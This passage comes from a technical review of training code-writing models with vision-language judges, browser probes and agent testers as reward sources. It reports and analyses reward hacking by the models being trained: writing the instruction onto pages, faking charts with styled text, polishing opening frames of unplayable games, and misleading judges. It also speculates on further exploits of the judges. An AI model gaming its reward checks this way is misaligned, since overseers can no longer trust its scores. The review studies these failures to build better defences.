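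The judge replies in a fixed format with a whole number from 0 (terrible) to 10 (perfect) and a short justification. A script extracts the number and divides it by 10, so a 7 becomes a reward of 0.7. Code that can't be converted into a page gets −0.3. If the script can't find a number in the reply, the reward is 0, so a good page that receives a garbled reply gets the same reward as a page rated 0.

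The prompt doesn't specify how many points to deduct for a misplaced button compared with an ugly colour scheme, so the weighting depends on the judge and may vary from one page to the next.

Whole numbers also produce ties, and GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every rollout gets a 7. One remedy is to use the probability that the judge assigns to each possible score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, do this for judges of written answers:

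score = Σ x · p(x)

where x is a possible score and p(x) is its probability. If the judge gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, the score is 7.4. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 it is 7.1, although the judge's most likely answer is 7 in both cases.

In another experiment, the judge compared answers in pairs, and each answer's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Scoring eight answers separately takes only eight judgments, but comparing every pair takes 28, and training took roughly six times as long.

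### Whether the judge should see the code

The visual judge in *BoT-GRPO* normally sees no code. In some experiments, Yang and colleagues gave it the code so that it could also pick out up to three lines responsible for the faults it saw. Training could then penalize those lines more than the rest.

One version supplied the screenshot and the code in a single call and told the judge to score only the screenshot. Another used two calls. The judge scored the screenshot in the first, then received the code in the second, which couldn't change the score. Yang and colleagues measured how far the compile rate had fallen from its peak by the end of training:

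| Visual judge's role | Fall in compile rate |
|---|---|
| Overall score only | 0.050 |
| Score and faulty lines in one call, full weight | 0.236 |
| Score and faulty lines in one call, one-fifth weight | 0.108 |
| Score and faulty lines in two calls | 0.020 |

The paper concludes that code can bias a visual score even when the prompt forbids it. That is plausible, but reducing the weight alone more than halved the fall, and each figure seems to come from a single training run.

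The same team used Sonnet 4.5 as a second judge that reads only the code. When trained with rewards from just a compiler and a linter, the policy learned to write the beginning of a page followed by gibberish. About 74% of its programs passed the compile check, but many of the apps were blank. Adding the code judge solved this, and adding the visual judge further improved layout, spacing and legibility. Yang and colleagues therefore call the code judge necessary and the visual judge optional. However, they don't report a run with the visual judge alone, which would presumably also have given blank pages low scores.

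### ReLook's loop of criticism and revision

In ordinary GRPO, the policy receives only the judge's score, not its justification. Liu and colleagues, who built the Visual-ERM judge for charts and drawings, argue that a single number gives a policy no information about what to fix. *ReLook*, developed mainly at Tencent, passes the judge's criticism to the policy.

Its judge is Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. The judge is frozen, meaning that its weights don't change while the policy learns. The team trained two much smaller policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on a collection of 3,000 front-end tasks. Each rollout goes through these steps:

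1. The policy writes a plan and a complete page. Unless it considers the page flawless, it adds a marker that requests feedback.
2. A browser takes three screenshots of the full page, one when it has loaded, one a second later and one a second after that. If any screenshot is invalid, the render gate sets the reward to zero.
3. The judge receives the request, the code and all three screenshots together. It gives one score for how well the page follows the request, its layout, its typography and colours, and whether any requested interactions work.
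4. The judge also writes a critique, which the system adds to the policy's context. The policy then writes a revised page.
5. The system accepts the revision only if it scores higher than the best page so far. Otherwise the policy tries again, up to ten times. If every attempt fails, the system keeps the best page and stops.

The loop also stops when the policy no longer requests feedback or reaches the three-round limit. The timed screenshots can show an animation that never starts or a loading symbol that never goes away. But nobody presses the buttons, so the judge has to infer from the code whether they work.

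The reward is the average score of the accepted pages, multiplied by a length factor. The factor is 1 for outputs under 12,000 tokens and falls steadily to 0 at 14,000. If a short rollout has a first draft that scores 0.4 and two revisions that score 0.5 and 0.6, its reward is 0.5. A rollout that scores 0.6 on its first draft and stops gets 0.6, so the reward encourages good first drafts as well as good revisions.

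GRPO trains the policy only on tokens the policy wrote, because rewarding it for the judge's critique would make no sense. A small extra term in the training objective can teach the policy to imitate the critiques, which helps it review its own work without the judge.

### How a penalty taught the model to revise less

The acceptance rule was the team's second attempt to deal with revisions that made pages worse, which happened often even when the critique was good. They first gave a negative reward to any revision that scored below the previous version, but this led the policy to request feedback less often.

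Suppose a revision is equally likely to raise the score by 0.1 or lower it by 0.1, and that a fall carries a further penalty of 0.2. Revising then loses 0.1 on average, while stopping loses nothing. The model could also avoid the penalty by learning to revise well, but learning not to revise is much easier.

The acceptance rule removes this incentive. An accepted revision has to beat every earlier page in the rollout, so it always raises the average. As training went on, the policy revised more often and settled at about two rounds.

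*ReLook* describes the accepted pages as improving at every step, but this is true only of their scores. A judge's scores contain some random error, and the system doesn't score a page again before accepting it. If ten revisions were all exactly as good as the original, and the error in each score were independent, the original would have a 1 in 11 chance of getting the highest score. At least one revision would score higher than the original 91% of the time. Tied scores would lower that figure, but with so many attempts, some revisions are probably accepted only because of random error.

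### What ReLook gained and what it cost

The team tested the Qwen policy on 300 tasks from ArtifactsBench, a benchmark of interactive visual pages. A different model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the scores out of 100. Each row adds one part of the system to the row above:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 21.59 |
| Judge's reward | 24.89 |
| Zero reward for invalid renders | 25.84 |
| Acceptance rule | 27.88 |

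The judge's reward added 3.30 points, the render gate 0.95 and the acceptance rule 2.04. The paper says the acceptance rule had the largest impact, but by its own figures the judge's reward did. These gains may also depend on the order in which the team added the parts, and the team tried only one order.

The policy reached its final score of 27.88 with the 72-billion-parameter judge still criticizing its pages during the test. Without those critiques, the fully trained policy scored 25.44, a gain of 3.85 points from training. Training on the judge's reward alone, without any revision, had already supplied 3.30 of those points, so most of the benefit of the more elaborate training depended on keeping the judge available. For Llama, the judge's reward alone raised the score much less, from 21.04 to 21.67. Full training brought it to 22.32 without the judge during the test and 23.08 with it.

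People also preferred ReLook's pages. Five annotators ran pages from ReLook and the original Qwen model for 100 tasks without knowing which model had made which. By majority vote, ReLook's page was better on 50 tasks, about the same on 30 and worse on 20. This is good evidence that the system as a whole improved the pages. But the annotators didn't rate the simpler version trained without revision, so we can't tell from their votes how much of the improvement came from the judge's reward.

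Pages that looked better didn't always have better code. The team also ran two benchmarks that don't use a visual judge. One checks front-end programs with unit tests, and the other, Web-Bench, has 50 projects, each built up over 20 successive tasks.

| Policy and training | Unit tests passed | Web-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 65.00% | 3.00% |
| Qwen, judge's reward without revision | 63.25% | 3.48% |
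| Qwen, full ReLook | 67.50% | 4.20% |
| Llama, none | 57.50% | 2.50% |
| Llama, judge's reward without revision | 61.75% | 2.75% |
| Llama, full ReLook | 63.75% | 2.90% |

Training on the judge's score without revision raised Qwen's visual score by 3.30 points but lowered its unit-test result by 1.75, a drop small enough that it may be chance. Llama's unit-test result rose by 4.25 points under the same reward, so a visual reward doesn't generally damage code. But a rising visual score can't replace a test of whether the program works. The results on Web-Bench hardly changed in absolute terms. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 23.80% there.

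Training used 64 GPUs, half of them for the judge. Each step took 80 minutes, so the maximum of 40 steps would take about 53 hours, or around 3,400 GPU-hours. Keeping the judge involved after training also slows down answers, which took 123 seconds on average with screenshots and critiques and 18 seconds without.

### Changes to a picture that raise its score

If a judge gives higher scores for an irrelevant feature, training can reinforce that feature. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested for this bias in judges of generated images. They had eight vision-language models score 500 images from 0 to 5, each paired with the instruction used to generate it. They then altered the images without making them more faithful to the instructions, and had the models score them again.

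The changes included adjusting the brightness, adding the label "Reference Image", writing a keyword from the instruction on the picture, and writing out the whole instruction. For four of the judges, the average score changed by these percentages, with each range covering the different subjects tested, such as people, animals and indoor scenes:

| Judge | Brightness | "Reference Image" | Keyword | Whole instruction |
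|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.1 to +6.4 | −1.7 to +6.0 | +0.3 to +6.4 | +4.0 to +7.0 |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 to +13.7 | −7.6 to −0.4 | −1.2 to +9.7 | +7.5 to +44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.0 to +4.9 | −2.2 to +1.0 | +2.9 to +8.1 | +5.8 to +12.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | +0.4 to +15.8 | +7.4 to +36.6 | +4.9 to +29.9 | +39.1 to +109.6 |

Writing the whole instruction on the picture was the most reliable trick, raising the average score for all eight judges on all five subjects, much as a printed caption raises a CLIP score. The "Reference Image" label worked well only on some of the weaker judges, and it lowered GPT-4o's scores on every subject.

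The percentages make some effects look bigger than they are. GPT-4o's 44.1% is a rise from 1.14 to 1.64, half a point on a five-point scale. Hwang and colleagues also tried several settings for each change and reported the one that raised the score most. For brightness they tried 16, so the best one would probably beat the original by a little even if brightness made no difference. For GPT-4.1-mini, the most effective brightness setting for images of people darkened the images. The results for the written instruction are more convincing because they are larger and more consistent, although the team also chose the best of five positions there.

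Combining two changes usually raised scores further. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the best single change raised scores for indoor scenes by 17.1%, and the best pair raised them by 22.9%. Having the judge compare two sets of pictures directly didn't solve the problem either. After one set was altered, the judge preferred it on four subjects where that set had previously done no better than the other.

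Changing the judge's prompt barely helped. The team tried telling GPT-4.1-mini to disregard superficial changes, and separately had it reason step by step before scoring:

| Change to the picture | Standard prompt | Warning | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | +5.9% | +6.2% | +5.7% |
| "Reference Image" | +2.3% | +2.3% | +3.7% |
| Keyword | +6.6% | +6.2% | +5.6% |
| Whole instruction | +5.8% | +5.3% | +6.0% |

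### Judges that neglect the picture

A judge can also go wrong by relying too little on the picture. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, gave 26 models a question, a picture and a written answer, and had them score the answer from 1 to 10. Then they replaced the picture with a black rectangle or an unrelated image. The answer should now get a lower score, because nothing in the picture supports it. They measured the average of

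max(0, y − ŷ) / (y − 1)

where y is the original score and ŷ is the score after the change. A result of 0 means that the judge never lowered its score, and 1 means that it always dropped to the minimum.

| Judge | Black picture | Unrelated picture |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.082 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning | 0.445 | 0.862 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 0.556 | 0.905 |
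| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.751 | 0.904 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the judge used to train ReLook, is among the worst at lowering its score when the picture is blacked out. Its result of 0.082 means that an answer first scored 9 loses only about 0.7 points on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which produced ReLook's test scores, did far better.

In these tests, the judges rated written answers about pictures. A judge may well rely more on the picture when rating the picture itself. But the ReLook judge also receives the page's code, so it might give credit for things the code appears to describe but the screenshots don't show.

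Lee and colleagues also tested for three biases that are well known in judges of text, and reported the results in charts without exact figures. To test for position bias, they showed judges 200 pairs of answers in both orders, and some judges often changed their preference when the order changed. To test for verbosity bias, they padded answers with filler. The five judges they tested were even more vulnerable to this, and some strongly preferred the padded version. To test for self-preference, they compared the scores judges gave their own answers with the scores they gave other models' answers, and found that judges tended to favour their own.

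Position bias is fairly simple to correct. When Yang and colleagues compare two apps, they show the model the pair four times, with each app first twice, and take a majority vote, counting an even split as a tie. This cancels a constant preference for the first picture but takes four times as much compute.

A judge's neglect of the picture is harder to correct. Lee and colleagues wrote a prompt that makes the judge break down the criteria, inspect the question, picture and answer separately, and combine its findings. With GPT-5 mini, this raised the result for black pictures from 0.111 to 0.372 and for unrelated pictures from 0.183 to 0.399. But the judge became slightly less stable under harmless changes, and its response to a mismatched question fell from 0.995 to 0.852. A simpler reminder to check all three inputs also helped GPT-5 mini, but it made LLaVA-Critic-7B, a model trained specifically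 for judging, worse overall. Letting GPT-5 mini decline to give a score made little difference for black pictures, since it declined only 8.8% of the time.

### Which weaknesses a policy could exploit

A policy that writes web pages could produce most of the changes that Hwang and colleagues tested. It controls all the text on the page, so it could print the user's request as a heading or add a label such as "Reference design". A line of CSS, the language that sets a page's appearance, can brighten everything:

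```css
body { filter: brightness(1.1); }
```

The code-generating model can also draw borders around elements. Hwang and colleagues drew boxes around the main objects in their pictures, which raised the scores GPT-4o gave them by up to 80%. Borders, bright colours and headings have legitimate uses, so a developer can't simply ban them. "Log in", for example, is a keyword from the request but also a sensible heading for a login screen.

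If the judge reads the code, the policy could pad it with comments that describe features the page lacks. ReLook's length factor wouldn't discourage this until the output reached 12,000 tokens. The policy mostly can't exploit other biases. It can't choose the order in which a judge sees two pages or replace its screenshot with another picture. It might learn to imitate the judge's style, but it's unknown whether that would trigger self-preference in a visual judge.

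All of this is inference, because Hwang et al. and Lee et al. tested judges on fixed examples and didn't train a policy against them. The exploit that ReLook reports from training was the drop in revisions, not manipulation of the image. The closest observed case of image manipulation is the model that learned to write captions on its drawings when CLIP supplied the reward.

Even a weak bias could matter, however, because GRPO magnifies small gaps in score. Writing the instruction on outdoor scenes raised GPT-4.1's average score only from 2.81 to 2.92, but among equally good rollouts, a bonus of that size would determine which one training reinforced. Real differences between pages would often outweigh the bonus, but it would always favor pages that displayed the instruction.

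### Training with one judge and testing with another

A judge's score can be thought of as the true quality of a page plus an error. Training raises the total, and it may do so by raising the error:

training score = quality + error of the training judge

test score = quality + error of the test judge

If the training and test judges make unrelated errors, exploiting the training judge's errors doesn't raise a policy's test score. A training score that rises while the test score stays flat or falls is then a sign of reward hacking.

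Liu, Yu and colleagues demonstrated this with written answers. They trained judges with up to 14 billion parameters to imitate a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, then used them to train policies. When the judges gave a score without reasoning first, most policies eventually got the highest possible score from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Giving the judge a detailed rubric for each request didn't prevent it either, although the rubric made the judge agree more closely with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers.

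A second judge doesn't always reveal the problem. When the training judges reasoned before scoring, the policies' scores from the second judge, gpt-oss-120b, rose too. Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 outputs from one of these policies and found that it consistently misled the judges instead of answering the requests. The same policy, based on a model with only 8 billion parameters, also misled GPT-4.1 on a separate benchmark, where GPT-4.1 chose its creative writing over Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

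The judges probably shared weaknesses. The training judge had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning traces, and OpenAI developed both that model and GPT-4.1. When the team trained reasoning judges without those traces, the resulting policies misled the training judge but not gpt-oss-120b. This is consistent with similar judges making similar errors, though the judges also differed in how well they scored ordinary answers.

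By this standard, ReLook's pair of judges is a reasonable choice, because Qwen and Gemini come from different companies. Yang and colleagues trained with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tested with Claude Opus 4.6, both made by Anthropic. They also report the compile rate, which does not depend on a judge.

Even judges from different companies can make the same errors. GPT, Qwen and LLaVA models all gave higher scores to pictures with the instruction written on them. Judges may also miss the same faults because of what a system shows them. Both of ReLook's judges received screenshots taken before any interaction with the page, so neither could tell whether its buttons worked.

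## Testing what a screenshot cannot show

A page can look finished and still do nothing. Suppose the code for the login screen contains these three buttons:

```html
<button onclick="signIn('email')">Email</button>
<button onclick="signIn('google')">Google</button>
<button onclick="signIn('apple')">Apple</button>
```

If the rest of the page never defines `signIn`, the browser still draws all three buttons and raises no error until someone clicks one. The page's screenshot is identical to that of a working page, so the reliable way to tell the two pages apart is to open them and click the buttons.

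### How extra practice made games worse

*CogEvol* describes models that write teaching materials from a short brief, including web pages that students operate, such as simulations, diagrams and games. The reward for these pages originally came entirely from screenshots, which vision-language models scored for design, content and appearance at different screen sizes, so it did not test whether the pages worked when students used them.

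Games were the weakest type of page, so in one training run of the 4-billion-parameter model the team made them a third of each batch. Game scores fell by 12.1 points, while the other types that got extra weight all improved. An earlier run with few games had left game scores unchanged. The team concluded that the reward was at fault. An attractive opening frame scored well even if the game was unplayable, so training on more games gave the model more practice at producing attractive opening frames.

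The team then added an interaction probe, which operates the page's controls in a real browser and records whether they respond, and a hard-fail gate, which gives zero to a page that doesn't work, however good it looks. They trained again from the same checkpoint with the same data and schedule. This time games gained 5.8 points according to the paper's text, or 6.5 according to its results table, and 3D scenes gained 15.9. Only the reward changed, so this comparison is better controlled than most in the field. But it seems to rest on one run with each reward, and it can't separate the probe's effect from the gate's.

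The team had also trained the 27-billion-parameter model on the old reward. The new measure gives these scores out of 100:

| Type of page | Before training on pages | Old reward | Reward with probe and gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations | 62.8 | 64.7 | 64.4 |
| Diagrams | 62.1 | 66.0 | 64.4 |
| Games | 54.6 | 18.8 | 57.6 |
| Code exercises | 50.7 | 59.1 | 53.6 |
| 3D scenes | 58.8 | 57.6 | 64.8 |
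| Learning pages | 60.5 | 67.2 | 66.1 |
| All pages | 60.5 | 59.6 | 63.7 |

Game scores fell by 36 points on the new measure but only 9.7 on the old screenshot-based one. The overall average also understates the loss. It fell by less than a point because games were only 60 of the 500 test pages and the old reward produced the best scores on four of the six types.

### How the probe works

The probe opens a page in Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based. It finds the buttons, sliders, menus and drawing areas, operates them and records what changes. It is difficult to distinguish changes caused by these actions from changes that would have happened anyway.

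An early version of the probe compared the page's text and layout before and after each action. This failed on physics simulations, which usually draw on a canvas, an area that code paints directly. Changes inside a canvas don't affect the page's text or layout, so the probe missed them. It also counted a ticking timer elsewhere on the page as a response, so a page could pass even if its simulation ignored every control.

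The current version of the probe records the type, position and colour of each drawing command that the code sends to the canvas. It first leaves the page alone for a fixed time and counts the new commands that appear. It then operates a control and counts only the new commands beyond that baseline. A pendulum that swings the same way wherever the student puts the slider should therefore earn no reward. Most 3D scenes don't use these drawing commands, so the probe compares samples of pixels instead.

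Many simulations show an empty canvas until someone presses "Start". The probe therefore looks for a start button and presses it before testing anything else, and it clicks through step-by-step diagrams to the last stage. It takes the screenshots for the visual judges only after these steps, because the judges would otherwise mark down a working page for being blank.

A page with some dead controls loses part of its reward. The team considered this too lenient for a page that doesn't work at all, because good looks would still earn it a middling reward. The gate gives zero if any of these is true:

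- The probe operated every control it could, and nothing changed.
- A simulation's canvas is still one large block of uniform colour after the probe has pressed "Start".
- The canvas is blank in the same way at tablet or phone size.
- A game has only one control that the probe can operate, and it never changes anything. This usually means a title screen with a dead start button.

The probe cannot perform some actions, such as dragging a card into the right slot. It skips controls that require such actions and leaves them out of the statistics, so that good pages are not wrongly flagged. But a policy could avoid the test by building its games around dragging. It could also pass the test with meaningless responses. If each of the three buttons on the login screen only changed its label to "Signing in…", all three would pass. *CogEvol* reports neither exploit.

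The team's browser checks have also rejected good pages. To collect examples for fine-tuning, the team took 24,937 requests for which an earlier model had apparently written a broken page, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash write replacements. Only 17,561 passed. The team then found that the checker recognized only controls with the kind of identifiers sliders have, although valid simulations also use menus and checkboxes. Fixing this recovered 4,412 pages, about 60% of the rejects. The same kind of check had flagged the original pages as broken, so some of those were probably fine too. In reinforcement learning, this error would have taught the policy to use sliders for everything.

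The policy also found a way around the slide rules, which measured the geometry of any chart on a slide. It learned to build imitation charts out of styled text, which the rules didn't treat as charts. These may look convincing in a screenshot, but they contain no data for a teacher to edit. The team added a penalty for fake charts. The slide rules went through five versions, each fixing something the policy had just learned to exploit.

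### Evidence from outside the reward

The company uses one scoring system for both its training reward and its web page benchmark, so some of the gain may come from learning to score well on that particular system. An earlier bug in the test software also sent the models a general template instead of the lesson's topic, which made a gain of 4.8 points look like 11.6.

Manual tests give some independent support. Testers tried 24 interactive pages from a build trained on the old reward and 30 from CogEvol-27B, the released model. They counted a page as unusable if they couldn't enter it, its canvas was blank, or its main activity didn't work. Unusable pages fell from 6 of 24 (25%) to 3 of 30 (10%), and the share of fully usable pages rose from 58% to 67%. Testers could start all eight games in the later batch.

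The prompts differed between the two rounds, and the samples are small. If the nine unusable pages had been randomly distributed among the 54, the older build would have had six or more of them about 14% of the time. The team calls the result directional, which seems right.

The tests also suggest how much the gate misses. It found no dead pages among CogEvol-27B's 500 benchmark pages, but people found 3 unusable ones in 30. This gap is expected after training against the gate, because the failures that remain are mostly ones it can't detect.

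The team also tested both 27-billion-parameter versions on EE-Eval, a public benchmark of interactive explanations. Browser errors appeared on 11 of 127 pages from the version trained on the old reward and on 4 from the released version. However, the old version scored slightly higher on the benchmark itself, 57.96 to 57.50. All the topics were in computer science, so these results are weak evidence about games.

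The results in *CogEvol* support the claim that reinforcement learning can destroy what the reward can't measure, but not the paper's conclusion that it always will. The reward also didn't measure whether a page mixed two languages, yet this fault did not become more common. Testers found it on 6 of the 24 older pages and 4 of the 30 newer ones. Games may have suffered more because a policy can improve the opening frame by neglecting the rest of the game.

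### An agent that tries to use the site

The probe can check whether a control does something, but not whether it does what the user asked for. An agent tester is a model that can try to check this. It looks at the page, chooses an action, carries it out in a browser and compares the result with the request.

*WebGen-Agent* (Lu, Ren et al., 2025) combines an agent tester with a visual judge. A coding model writes a website, and the system installs and starts it. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a vision-language model, scores a screenshot of the landing page from 0 to 5 and suggests improvements. Once the coding model accepts the site's appearance, it writes test instructions, which an agent tries to follow by clicking, scrolling and typing. The test then gets a score from 1 (nearly everything fails) to 5 (everything works). The coding model can revise the site for up to 20 steps. At the end, the system keeps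 the version with the highest agent-test score, using the screenshot score to break ties.

One of the paper's examples is a website for distributing donated food. Its first version scored 3 for appearance and didn't reach the agent test. The next scored 5 for appearance but only 1 in the agent test, because the agent ran into a blank page. After another revision, the site still scored 5 for appearance, and its agent-test score rose to 3.

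In training, each step's reward is the sum of its two scores, and a missing agent test counts as 0. The food website's three steps would get 3, 6 and 8. The system compares these with the rewards of every step in every rollout for the same request. If these three steps were the whole group, their advantages would be −1.30, +0.16 and +1.14, so training would mostly reinforce the last edit. Ordinary GRPO would give all three edits the same advantage.

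Lu and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on about 700 working sessions of DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. They then used reinforcement learning on 500 requests, with five rollouts each. They tested the result on WebGen-Bench, a benchmark with 647 tests of 101 requested websites:

| Training | Test score (partial passes count half) | Appearance (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 1.6 |
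| Fine-tuning only | 38.9% | 3.4 |
| Then screenshot score only | 40.2% | 3.5 |
| Then agent-test score only | 40.4% | 3.4 |
| Then both, one advantage per rollout | 42.5% | 3.5 |
| Then both, one advantage per step | 45.4% | 3.7 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating the stronger model. The agent-test score alone was hardly better than the screenshot score alone, even on tests of whether the site worked. Using both helped much more, perhaps partly because a sum of two scores produces fewer ties. Qwen2.5-VL-32B also ran the benchmark's functional tests, so any consistent errors it made in training could have inflated the final result.

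Reviewers judged 93.6–95.6% of the screenshot scores and 89.6–92.2% of the agent-test scores to be accurate, depending on the models involved. These figures probably overstate the accuracy. The reviewers saw each score before judging it, which may have made them more likely to agree. For agent tests, they read a record of the agent's actions instead of using the site themselves, so they could have accepted a high score for a site with a fault that the agent never reached.

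The team also found that 98.3% of the test instructions covered at least three-quarters of what the user had asked for, but the agent may not have carried out every instruction. The paper is inconsistent about which model scores the agent test. One passage names the coding model, which would mean that the policy scores its own output during training, while others name Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

### Comparing the page before and after each action

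A score for a whole test session shows little about which actions worked. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write browser games and judges each test action separately. A testing agent gets up to eight turns per game. On each turn it receives the current screenshot, the code and a record of its earlier actions, then chooses what to click, press or move. The browser's clock stops while the agent decides, so it doesn't lose fast games because of its own response time.

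After each action, a judge receives the request, the screenshots from before and after, and the browser's record of what the action hit. It scores the action from 0 to 100:

score = 0.40 · stability + 0.25 · feedback + 0.25 · execution + 0.10 · progress

Stability measures whether the page still displays properly. Feedback measures how clearly the page responded, execution measures whether the action reached its target, and progress measures whether the action advanced the game.

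The judge also classifies failures so that the page isn't penalized for the agent's mistakes, such as a click that misses a button. If a click hits a button that should work and nothing happens, the page is probably broken. A chess game that clearly rejects an illegal move can still score well. Another judge then combines the written assessments into a score for the whole page and caps it for serious faults. For example, a page whose required start button doesn't work can score at most 35 out of 100.

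The team trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 640 requests, nearly all for games. They tested it on WebGen-Bench and on the games in Cookie-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent plays each game and software scores how it looks and works:

| Training | WebGen-Bench | Game appearance | Game function |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 81.5 | 56.1 |
| Agent-based judge | 52.2 | 71.3 | 60.5 |
| Plus penalty for looking worse than a reference | 56.8 | 82.3 | 58.2 |
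| Plus extra credit for code that worked | 56.9 | 87.5 | 63.2 |

With only the agent-based judge, the games worked better but looked much worse, the reverse of what happened with CogEvol's old reward. The policy had learned to simplify its pages and keep a few interactions that were easy to verify. Appearance was part of the score, but the judge that set the final score received only written assessments, which may have made the decline in appearance easier to miss. Lu and colleagues saw a milder version without training. When they added agent tests to DeepSeek-V3's workflow, its test score rose by 3.3 points, but its appearance score fell from 3.6 to 3.4.

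To prevent this, Wang and colleagues compared each page's best screenshot with one from a page that GPT-5.5 had written for the same request. A page lost points if it looked clearly worse but gained none for looking better. This restored the games' appearance and improved results on WebGen-Bench, but it eliminated about half of the gain in game function. When the team instead used pages the policy had written before training as references, the results were similar at first, but several scores later declined.

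The last row adds a way to credit particular lines of code. The browser records which functions run during each successful action, and training gives the tokens in those functions more of the credit. This made the games work better. It also raised their appearance score by 5.2 points, though it's less clear why.

The results depended heavily on the choice of tester. The main results used GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, to play and judge the games. With the smaller Qwen3.6-27B instead, the WebGen-Bench score reached only 49.2, and the combined game score rose from 68.8 to 68.9.

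### Writing the test in advance

A script can check for a specific result without a model to operate the page. In *InterWebCoder*, Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026) had an agent use real websites and recorded its actions and the results. A coding model then rebuilt each site as a clean, self-contained page and wrote a script to repeat the actions. One script clicks a "Follow" button and checks that its label changes to "Following". In reinforcement learning, half of the reward is the share of checks that pass, and the other half is the CLIP similarity between the generated and recorded screens at each stage.

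The script finds the button by an exact identifier in the code, such as `follow-button-salesforce`, so it would fail a page whose working button has a different identifier. Xiao and colleagues prepared the policy for this by fine-tuning it on verified pages, with double weight on the identifiers. The method also needs a recorded session for each training task. To use it for a login screen described only in words, someone would have to write the test first.

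The method worked well for copying recorded sites. On IWR-Bench, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score for completing the required actions from 20.6 to 46.4. Fine-tuning alone lowered the score to 15.8, and reinforcement learning alone raised it to 31.5. An agent operates the benchmark's pages, so the gain doesn't depend on the team's own scripts.

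### Coverage, cost and false verdicts

| Method | What it can check | Time per page | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| General probe (*CogEvol*) | Whether controls change anything | 7.5–13 seconds, including screenshots | Passes meaningless responses |
| Prepared script (Xiao and colleagues) | Whether specified actions have specified results | Over 97% less than an agent tester | Fails working pages that use unexpected identifiers |
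| Agent tester (Wang and colleagues) | Whether actions do what the user asked | About 3 minutes | Misses faults and raises false alarms |

Xiao and colleagues also tried using an agent to test pages during training. The agent took 214 seconds per page and accounted for 40% of the training time. It succeeded on only 65.8% of its tasks. They treat this as a sign that agents are unreliable, though defects in the pages presumably caused some of the failures.

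Wang and colleagues' tester cost about 34 cents per page, or $1,075 for the 3,200 pages in their training run. That is affordable for a small run, but scoring the roughly nine million outputs in DeepSeekMath's training at the same price would cost about $3 million.

Eight turns also can't cover everything on a large website. *WebTestBench* (2026), which measures how well agents find faults in web applications, reports that a full check typically takes dozens of turns and millions of tokens. Wang and colleagues' tester used about 122,000 tokens per page.

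Even a longer test can give the wrong verdict. The agents in *WebTestBench* left requirements out of their test plans, mistook normal page updates for failures, and tended to pass a feature when they had no clear evidence either way. *Vision2Web* (2026), a benchmark for website development, attributes most of its tester's remaining errors to hallucinated reasoning.

*EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents modify web applications, offers more encouraging evidence. Engineers reviewed 100 functional tests without seeing the testing agent's verdicts, and exactly matched 87% of those verdicts. The average scores were almost identical, 0.775 from the engineers and 0.770 from the agent, so its errors were about as often too generous as too harsh. However, the engineers worked from the agent's screenshots and actions, so they too could have missed faults that it never reached.

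*Are Autonomous Web Agents Good Testers?* (2025) treats false alarms as preferable to missed faults, because a person can review the alarms afterwards. In reinforcement learning, nobody reviews the individual verdicts, so each false alarm penalizes working code. If the tester always rejects a good design, the policy can learn to avoid it.

The CogEvol team would like to replace its probe with a lightweight agent that reads the labels on a page and checks whether each response makes sense. Scoring a batch of 64 pages now takes 55 to 81 seconds, within the 120 seconds the training schedule allows. The team estimates that a general-purpose web agent would need at least five minutes for a single page.

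## Combining the checks into one reward

Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each rollout, so a system that runs several checks has to combine their results. It can take a weighted sum, or it can use some of the checks as gates. In a weighted sum, a good result on one check can make up for a bad result on another. A rollout that fails a gate gets zero, or some other fixed low score, however well it does on the other checks.

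A page that doesn't render is nearly always useless, so a render check works well as a gate, which gives zero reward to any page that fails. A vision-language model's score is a matter of degree and contains some error. If the score were also used as a gate, with zero reward for every page scored below 3 out of 5, a small error could reduce a good page's reward to zero. If the score were added to the other rewards instead, the same error would lower the total by only a fraction of a point.

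### Four pages under three rewards

Many systems use both. Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *WebVibe*, train models to rebuild multi-page websites from screenshots, a short description and a set of images. Their reward is

R = g · (0.5·F + 0.5·V)

Here g is the render gate, which is 1 if the code is complete, starts without errors and displays something, and 0 otherwise. F is the share of scripted browser checks that the site passes, such as following a link or filtering a list. V is a vision-language model's score for how closely the site matches the original screenshots. Both F and V range from 0 to 1.

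Suppose a policy writes four pages. Page A is handsome but dead, B is plain but works, C is middling and D doesn't render. Under the formula they get 0.45, 0.70, 0.55 and 0, with a mean of 0.425. The table shows each reward minus the group's mean, which decides whether GRPO encourages or discourages a page:

| Page | V | F | Appearance alone | WebVibe's formula | Formula with A set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
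| A | 0.9 | 0 | +0.40 | +0.025 | −0.3125 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | +0.275 | +0.3875 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.10 | +0.125 | +0.2375 |
| D | none | none | −0.50 | −0.425 | −0.3125 |

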